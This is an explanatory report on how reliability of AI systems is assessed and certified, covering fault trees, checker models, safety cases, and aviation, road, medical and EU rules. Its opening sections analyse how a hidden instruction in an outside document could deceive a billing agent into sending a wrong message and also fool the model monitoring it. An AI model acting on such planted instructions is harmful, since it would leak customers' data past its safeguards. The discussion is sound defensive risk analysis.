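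That 1 percent is hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would have to see about 300 failures of one safeguard, none of them shared with the other, to be 95 percent confident that the shared portion is below 1 percent. In normal use, each safeguard fails about five times a year, so this would take 60 years. The engineer could instead send about 300,000 planted messages through both safeguards, provided they resemble real ones.

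A single cause can also produce the original mistake and defeat a safeguard. A hidden instruction that deceives the agent may also deceive the model that reads its messages. If it always does, only the address check can stop the 1,000 such attempts a year, and these alone cause about one leak a year. The fault tree would underestimate this risk if the engineer used the reading model's average miss rate for every kind of message.

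### When one model checks another

Companies often use one language model to check another, so they need to know how often both make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models.

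The measure is limited because some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so any good model may choose them, and because some questions are harder than others. It also doesn't give the rate needed for a fault tree, which is how often the checker misses the mistakes that the first model actually makes. Questions that are hard for both models can raise that rate well above the checker's average, as shared difficulty does when people check machines.

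For example, a model might get 5 percent of its answers wrong. If a checker from the same developer misses 10 percent of errors in a standard test but 50 percent of this model's errors, then 2.5 percent of all answers are wrong and pass the check, instead of the 0.5 percent expected from the standard test. A different developer's checker might miss 20 percent of errors in the standard test but only 30 percent of this model's, which would leave 1.5 percent. The company using the model should choose the second checker, even though it does worse on the standard test. It can find this out only by collecting the model's real errors and running both checkers on them.

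### Putting probabilities on unprecedented harm

Probabilistic risk assessment extends fault trees to cover the consequences of a failure. Analysts trace each path from an initial fault to the harm it could cause, then estimate how likely the path is and how severe the harm would be. The method became prominent in the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power, where engineers have failure data for many components.

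Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the usual version suits AI badly. Analysts can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may find a route to failure that nobody drew on the tree. Their version starts from a checklist of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, assessors write scenarios and break them into steps, for example

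P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

The assessors rate severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They rate likelihood in nine bands, most spanning a factor of ten or more, from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion. They record their evidence and assumptions, compare estimates with colleagues and reconsider large disagreements. The final report gives the highest remaining estimates.

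Broad probability bands show uncertainty that a single number would hide, but that uncertainty multiplies across steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the scenario's probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The summary score also takes the highest risk among the scenarios instead of adding them up. A hundred separate scenarios that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance give a total chance of about 1 in 100, but the summary would still show 1 in 10,000. A reader would have to notice the number of scenarios in a separate table. Wisakanto and colleagues had planned case studies but not carried them out when they published, so the paper doesn't show whether separate teams would reach similar answers.

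The research organisation SaferAI has estimated AI risk in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the harm without AI, choose indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how those scores would change each part of the model, and combine the answers by simulation.

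Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 100 attackers each made ten attempts a year, with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to about $51 million.

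Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a common way of collecting expert judgement. Language models playing experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated damage. The increase was even larger for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks used.

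The human experts differed most on quantities such as the number of attackers, and on the effects of AI that could do harder tasks. The simulated experts usually gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty. Their lower uncertainty is weak evidence that their estimates were more accurate, since language models tend to share errors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

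Shared errors matter for human experts too. If each of the four factors could be off by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the total would usually be within a factor of nine. If the experts were too optimistic about all four, the total could be off by a factor of 81. A simulation that draws the four factors independently would miss this possibility.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends the use of experts on the grounds that many AI risks have no precedent, and notes that the US nuclear regulator uses experts too. But the lack of precedent makes it hard to check whether the experts are right. By the 3/n rule, ten years without a certain kind of attack are compatible with a rate of up to about three per decade.

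Informed people can disagree widely about the risk of the same system, as they did about the Space Shuttle. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights is 39 percent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

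### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in some industries require one. It can combine proofs, test results, fault trees and expert judgement, and it has to state how each supports the conclusion. A short case for the billing agent might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The agent causes no more than one leak per 10 million tasks |
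| First subclaim | It attempts a wrong message in at most 5 tasks per 10,000 |
| Evidence | Four wrong messages in 20,000 realistic test tasks |
| Second subclaim | The two safeguards together miss at most 1 wrong message in 5,000 |
| Evidence | They caught all of 15,000 planted messages |
| Argument | 5/10,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 10 million |
| Side claims | Planted messages are as hard to catch as real ones, and the tested versions are the ones in use |
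| Defeater | No planted message came from a hidden instruction, which might deceive both the agent and the model that checks it |

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories and gives incomplete evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples. The defeater in the table is serious because, as the fault tree showed, hidden instructions alone could cause one leak a year, the most the main claim allows. The company could test the safeguards on messages containing such instructions, stop the agent from reading outside documents, or withdraw the claim.

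The main advantage of a safety case is that someone outside the company can find this gap. The writer has to state which messages the tests covered and why they represent the rest. Without that explanation, a report of 15,000 successful tests can look convincing despite the gap. The case also shows which subclaims an update affects. If the company replaces the agent's model, the first subclaim loses its evidence, and the second may too if the new model makes different mistakes.

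### Objections and replies

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades.

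*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, responds to this problem by requiring an active search for defeaters. It recommends writing counterclaims and whole countercases, which argue that the system is unsafe, and recording each defeater and the answer to it in the final document. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats personal bias as a possible defeater. These measures help only if the people looking for defeaters are free to find them. A countercase may have the same blind spots as the original case if the team that built the system writes it, or if a language model writes it about a case drafted by a similar model.

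Another objection is false precision. If a case needs 50 independent subclaims, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 61 percent. If the subclaims may not be independent, it could be anything from 50 to 99 percent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite this difficulty and accept that it partly applies to their own method, but they believe stating ranges and simulating their combined effect still allows confident conclusions.

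Supporters of Assurance 2.0 hold that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement, a view that *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates. Assessors may instead judge that they have dealt with each doubt well enough and call the result "adequate". This avoids a misleading calculation, but if two assessors disagree, they can't say by how much.

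*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example about cyber misuse that includes the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day" and a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim. The developer can answer the defeater, reduce the problem, or list it as a residual doubt that someone must accept before release. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, because that depends on the use and the possible harm, so someone still has to decide. Testing also could not show that monitoring detects "all" attacks. Catching all of 300 simulated attacks would support a detection rate of only about 99 percent, and only for similar attacks.

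Unknown hazards are the hardest problem, because a safety case or fault tree includes only the dangers that someone thought of. Checklists and countercases can reveal more hazards, but they can't show that none are missing. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their method can't fully address unknown hazards or guarantee safety. A certifier can count the new hazards found in each independent review. If the latest review found several serious ones, others probably remain, but if it found none, either few remain or the reviewers all overlooked the same things.

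## Certification in aviation, road vehicles and medicine

Certifiers have to decide whether to approve a system before most of the evidence about its reliability exists. Aviation authorities judge software mainly by how its makers developed it. Road authorities outside the United States increasingly judge the whole vehicle and the company behind it. Medical regulators judge a single product, largely by its test results. Only medical regulators routinely see a measured error rate for the software, and they accept error rates that no aviation authority would accept.

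### Why line-by-line assurance fails in aviation

Aviation authorities certify a whole type of aircraft, including its software. The maker has to calculate how often the hardware will fail, but not how often the software will. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in guidance from March 2024 that engineers treat only hardware as failing at random. The calculation behind a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours therefore excludes programming mistakes.

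In aviation, the maker of a system follows a development process whose strictness depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes five design assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. Engineers write down what the software must do, divide this into finer requirements, and trace the code back to them, because code that doesn't trace to a requirement may do something nobody intended. They then run tests based on the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

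Neither check works on a neural network. The first fails because the network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training program has adjusted, and no single weight carries out a requirement. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the second fails because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage.

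### The draft standard for learned components

In 2019 EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International, its American counterpart, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee's draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models with the data processing they need to run.

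Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from requirements to detailed design and back up through tests at each level. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, the developers of a network that finds the runway in a camera image state how accurate it must be, and in what light and weather. They collect images that cover those conditions, divide them into training, validation and test sets, train the network and check it against the requirements. In the second V, they turn the network into software for the aircraft's computer, following existing standards. They must also show that the network still performs as it did after training, because that computer is smaller and may, for example, store numbers less precisely.

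The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, which engineers normally assign to functions whose failure would be "major" and should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred simulators could complete in about four months. Level B corresponds to one failure in 10 million hours, which the same simulators would need 34 years to demonstrate. The committee says it set the limit because the technology is new, but the limit also falls about where testing becomes impractical.

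The standard is late. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. By August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and had moved the date to June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee's web page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Worked examples should follow in June 2027.

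The first edition also leaves out human factors. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on them, ER-43, also a draft due on December 31. A company that builds an assistant for pilots could follow all of ED-324 without studying how pilots respond when the assistant is wrong.

Without waiting for the standard, the FAA settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, which used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes. Collins chose a level D function, the lowest level with any safety effect, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. The company submitted the network's design, its intended operating conditions, a description of the training data, and test results. The FAA then agreed with Collins on what would count as compliance.

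### Error rates and pilots under EASA's guidance

For learned components, EASA departs from the rule that software has no failure rate. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, the maker should derive a cautious estimate of each failure's probability from the model's measured performance. One method adds two quantities:

error in operation ≤ error on the development data + generalisation gap,

where the gap is a bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. If the runway network is wrong on 1 image in 1,000 during development and the bound on the gap is 2 in 1,000, the maker should assume 3 in 1,000.

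EASA cautions that these quantities are averages. An average of 3 in 1,000 could come from a network that is wrong on 30 percent of images in fog and never wrong otherwise, if fog makes up 1 percent of its images. The figure is also a rate per image, so at ten images a second the network would get 108 images wrong an hour. Software that compares successive images could filter out these errors if they were scattered, but not if they came in an unbroken run on final approach. The maker therefore has to analyse the filter as well, and EASA wants evidence that errors are uncorrelated wherever a design depends on duplicate components.

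EASA also classifies AI by how it shares decisions with people:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | |
| 1A, 1B | AI supports the person's perception or choices, and the person acts | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | AI carries out tasks in a fixed division of work, under full oversight | Configuring the aircraft for approach |
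| 2B, collaboration | AI shares some authority and can redivide the tasks during flight | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person steps in only when safety requires it | One operator supervising many drones |
| 3B | AI decides and acts without supervision | |

EASA calls level 2 "human-AI teaming". In its example of a descent, the AI controls the speed and the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude. They are in series, because the descent goes wrong if either fails. The pilot's ability to override the AI adds a safeguard in parallel, but only if the pilot is also watching the speed.

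Applicants also have to ensure that the system carries no risk of creating over-reliance, but nobody could show that the risk is zero. In the Pakistani trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did markedly worse when the advice contained errors. An applicant could instead measure how often pilots catch planted errors. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

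None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025 and took comments until March. As of September 2026, it had not published its responses or a planned second proposal for particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft extending the guidance to level 3 and accepted comments on it until August 12.

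The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* is dated June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024. It assesses existing verification methods along with run-time assurance, and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

In the other report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try out an alternative to prescribed processes, a safety argument built around three "overarching properties". The maker must show that the specification captures what users need (intent), that the system meets it (correctness), and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). They apply this argument to a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the runway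 after touchdown, and assume level A, which ED-324 excludes. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

### Four standards for road vehicles

The road industry has divided the problem among several standards, which are voluntary unless a regulator or customer insists on them. Each covers a different reason why a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian:

| Standard | What it covers | Example | Failure rate |
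|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A faulty chip loses the braking command | Fixed targets, for random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing has malfunctioned, including foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but low sun hides the pedestrian | The maker sets and justifies a target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The training images included few wheelchair users | Derived from the vehicle's safety requirements |
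| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole vehicle that drives itself | Nobody considered people walking away from a broken-down car | The maker chooses and defends its measures |

At its strictest level, ISO 26262 allows random hardware failures to cause a given hazard about once in 100 million hours. It sets no such limit for software and, as in aviation, relies on the development process instead.

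ISO 26262 accounts for the driver through a rating called controllability. Engineers judge how many drivers could avoid harm after a given malfunction. For a severe and common hazard, the function gets the strictest of four levels if fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid harm, the second strictest if 90 to 99 percent could, and the third if at least 99 percent could. Engineers therefore have to prove less about the machine when more drivers could avoid harm.

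The evidence for that skill can be weak. The standard accepts a test in which 20 drivers all cope as support for the middle rating, but by the zero-failure bound, this shows only that at least about 86 percent of drivers would cope. Showing 99 percent would take about 300 drivers with no failures. A rating based on alert test drivers may also be too generous for people who have been supervising an automated system for an hour. A driverless car has no driver whose skill could count toward the rating.

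ISO 21448 covers the more typical failures of learned software. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. They can test known scenarios directly, but for unknown ones they depend on long drives and simulation, which have all the limits of zero-failure tests.

### Road law

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection. The federal regulator relies mostly on crash reports and recalls after the cars are on the road, as it has with Waymo, although states can require permits. In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

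UN Regulation 157 has allowed such approvals since 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane, at first up to 60 kilometres an hour and later up to 130. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when asked. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car begins slowing to a stop.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and put it forward for a vote in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027. The draft requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also requires audits of the company's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release.

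Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words, requiring ministers to write safety principles that secure a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, but it is harder to measure because nobody records careful drivers' miles separately. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how it drives, but must respond when it signals them to take over. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

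The European Union has come closest to setting a numerical safety limit. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but let manufacturers justify the safety of their vehicles in other ways. Demonstrating that a vehicle meets that limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's driverless total through June 2026.

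### Medical devices

In the United States, the FDA authorises each device for a particular use. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process, and high-risk devices need full premarket approval. The maker must also run a quality system that the FDA can inspect, but the case for authorising a diagnostic program usually depends on its results on patients' data.

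These results do include a failure rate. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 patients, it identified about 87 percent of those with the disease. It therefore missed about 13 percent, a probability of failure on demand too high for even the least stringent safety integrity level. That rate can still be acceptable in medicine, because many of these patients would otherwise have no eye examination, and a missed case may be found at the next one.

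How far the FDA tests the clinician and the device together depends on what the maker says the device is for:

- For programs that work without a specialist, such as IDx-DR, the trial measures the program's own result.
- For programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue, the maker mostly tests the program alone, for accuracy and speed.
- For programs that mark suspicious areas or suggest a diagnosis, the maker usually has to show that clinicians do better with the program than without it.

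Studies that test clinicians and an AI program together typically have a group of clinicians read the same few hundred cases with and without the program. However, a far larger share of the cases show disease than in a clinic, and the studies end too soon to show whether months of use make clinicians less watchful. For devices whose misuse could cause serious harm, the FDA also expects usability tests, commonly with at least 15 people from each group of users. If all 15 avoid a dangerous mistake, up to 18 percent of users might still make it.

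A 2016 law exempts some software from review as a medical device. A program that advises doctors qualifies if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The exemption relies on the doctor as a safeguard but doesn't require anyone to measure how well that safeguard works, and in the planted-error experiments it often worked badly.

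The FDA's process handles updates better than certification in aviation or road vehicles does. Since 2022, the law has allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan lists the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, describes the tests that each new version must pass, and assesses the risks. If a version passes, the maker can release it without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

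If the acceptance limits in such a plan allow each version to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one that the FDA originally reviewed prevents this drift. Similarly, the 2022 law allows competitors to claim equivalence only to the version from before any changes under the plan.

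### Does a sound process show a low failure rate?

Aviation's approach assumes that careful development produces reliable software. The best evidence for this is that airliners have flown for decades on software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and crashes caused by code that departed from its requirements are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that no test could have established this in advance. If certifiers had insisted on a measured failure rate, they could not have approved computer-controlled airliners. The assumption is also plausible because a reviewer reading code can find a mistake that would take a million hours of testing to appear.

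Sceptics reply that this record reflects whole aircraft, including their backup systems, cautious designs and trained pilots, so nobody knows how much of it is due to the software process. The process also checks software against requirements that may be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software was largely doing what its designers had specified. In a learned component, training data replace much of the specification, which leaves more room for this kind of mistake.

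Learned components give the sceptics another argument, because two networks trained on the same data by the same procedure can make different errors if they start from different random weights. Their development records would look the same, so an auditor couldn't tell from them which network is better. This supports the FAA's complaint, reported by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

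Defenders of process argue convincingly that a measured error rate is meaningless if test images leaked into the training set, if the labels were wrong, or if the network on the aircraft differs from the one in the laboratory, and that only a record of the development can rule these out. For failure rates high enough to measure, this mostly settles the dispute, because a credible rate requires both a test and a development record. SAE International and EUROCAE themselves describe the draft as performance-based. However, they also treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, which is an odd description of a network with an expected error of 3 in 1,000.

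The dispute remains for failure rates too low to measure. For these, the value of a process audit depends on the share of reliable systems that pass it divided by the share of unreliable ones that pass. If 95 percent of reliable systems and half of unreliable ones pass, a certifier who starts at even odds that a system is reliable will be 66 percent confident after it passes. For 90 percent confidence, the audit would have to reject about nine in ten unreliable systems. If reliable and unreliable systems pass equally often, passing shows only that the developers took care.

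Nobody has published this ratio for any of the standards in this section. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was keeping the records needed to check such claims, and the same is true here. Regulators could begin with low-risk components, which fail often enough for the failures to be counted. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the components approved under ED-324 meet their targets, regulators would have to follow 29 of them and find that all 29 do. They have none to follow yet because the standard is still a draft.

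## Standards and outside testing for general-purpose AI

A program that reads eye scans has one use, so a certifier can ask how often it misses the disease. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot or an office agent, has no fixed use and therefore no fixed operating conditions. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 1 of 10,000 meeting requests and in 1 of 50 drug-dose calculations. In an office where 1 percent of requests are dose calculations and the rest are meeting requests, it fails about 3 times in 10,000. In a clinic where the two are equally common, it fails about once in 100, more than 30 times as often. A certifier therefore has to choose a place and a job before stating a failure rate for the assistant.

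### What EU law requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 depend on how a system is used. A system is high-risk if, for example, it ranks job applicants, scores people's credit or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life and state its accuracy in the instructions. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose.

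The Act leaves those thresholds to the provider. A company that sells a program for shortlisting applicants could set the limit at one wrongly rejected applicant in 20 or one in 200, and would have to defend its choice. For most standalone high-risk systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

The Act requires the provider to design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. It also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. But the provider doesn't have to measure how often supervisors catch errors. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered the accuracy even of trained doctors. The Act comes closest to regulating the joint system in a rule on identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a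 match until two people have separately confirmed it, but the rule sets no limit on how often both may be wrong.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify. Factory workers might come to rely on a general-purpose assistant to spot dangerous readings, but it wouldn't be a safety component if its provider sold it as a convenience. The Act partly closes this gap, because a company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

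Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. These risks concern severe, large-scale harm, not how often a model gets a customer's question wrong.

### Late standards and new dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific requirements. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and human oversight among the requested subjects.

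The first standard took effect on October 14, 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government, showed most of the others still in draft in July:

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In effect since October 14, 2026 |
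| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, German comment period closed October 7, 2026 |
| Logging and transparency | prEN 18229-1 and 18229-2 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of language processing | ISO/IEC 23282 | International draft in July 2026 |

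None of the main European drafts on the Luxembourg list has robustness in its title.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The amending regulation cites the late standards as one reason for changing the Act. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in products.

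The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure. A draft can skip the formal vote if the comment stage goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition. Companies may therefore use a weak test until that edition appears, even if a reviewer has pointed out the weakness.

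The Act contains no numerical limit on errors, and these standards are unlikely to add a general one. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the oversight draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. A committee couldn't sensibly choose one maximum error rate for both exam marking and border control. It could, however, require every provider to run a trial in which people use the system with planted errors, and to report the share of those errors they catch. The published scope doesn't mention such a trial.

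### Certifying a company and measuring its product

EN 18286, the first standard to take effect, covers how a provider organises its work. So does ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. To get a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks and corrects problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

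A 42001 certificate indicates that a company has assessed its risks and followed its own procedures, not that its AI system has a low failure rate. Suppose two companies run refund agents, one of which makes a wrong payment in 1 case out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 20. Both companies could hold the certificate, because the second might have assessed the risk and decided that it could afford the losses. A buyer who relied on the certificate to compare the agents would miss a 50-fold difference in their failure rates. The certificate is still useful, because a company can't produce a credible failure rate without records of versions, tests and complaints.

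Other international standards deal with the system itself, though many are unfinished. ISO/IEC 25059, now under revision, lists the qualities to assess, including robustness and how well users can control the system. ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to calculate performance measures, and the 42119 series covers testing. The TS 22440 series covers the use of AI in safety functions, which are also the subject of IEC 61508.

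Agreed measures prevent some misleading claims. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but misses every case. A standard that requires reporting the share of missed cases as well as accuracy would reveal this. But an agreed measure doesn't determine which cases belong in the test or what score is good enough.

### Guidance on running benchmarks

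In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has drafted voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into choosing a test that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". It has published its advice on statistical error separately.

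The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, built on this draft in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The paper advises them to define what they are measuring before they start, check the automatic grader against human judgements on a sample of answers, and record every change they make to the prompts. It also warns that evaluators who automate are tempted to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

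Much of the guidance concerns elicitation, finding the prompts and settings that bring out a model's abilities. An evaluator needs to see a model's best performance to judge whether it could help with a cyberattack, while a buyer needs to know how it performs with ordinary users and prompts. The network says that reliability tests should reflect how the model would behave in practice, but it leaves out agents, studies of people using AI and the interpretation of results, which someone certifying people and AI working together would need most.

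NIST also launched a voluntary testing programme in July. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers can submit a model for tests on data they have never seen, at first in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST cautions that the results don't predict performance in all real uses and aren't a government endorsement.

Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for each organisation to design its own assessment, because uses of AI vary so much. A hospital that followed it would get results more relevant to its own work than those from a shared benchmark, but harder to compare with other hospitals' results.

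### Agents

Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST aims to produce voluntary guidelines that industry can use in writing standards. NIST set out three lines of work for the initiative, which did not include reliability: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the researchers who developed the twelve reliability metrics, argues that NIST should treat reliability as part of security because an unreliable agent is a security problem even when nobody attacks it. If an agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests, the company isn't enforcing its own rules. The researchers want companies to set reliability thresholds before an agent leaves testing, with stricter ones for agents that handle money,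 and to repeat the tests at regular intervals. They also ask NIST to link these thresholds to particular uses, as safety integrity levels link targets to the severity of harm.

Their protocol runs each task five times, which is enough to expose an erratic agent but not to certify a dependable one, since five successes on a task are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45 percent on that task. The researchers also accept lower reliability where a person approves each action, arguing that oversight makes up for the agent's shortcomings. The experiments with planted errors suggest that a company should measure how well oversight does this before relying on it.

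### Who would do the testing

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, counts over 524 firms in the British market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and the companies behind them. These firms added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, or roughly £2 million each. Independent assurance firms, whose main business is checking other people's systems from outside, make up a relatively small part of this market and face "numerous barriers".

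Companies can already buy certification for their AI systems through the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme, which assesses transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These matter to the people an AI system affects, but a system could do well on all four and still often be wrong.

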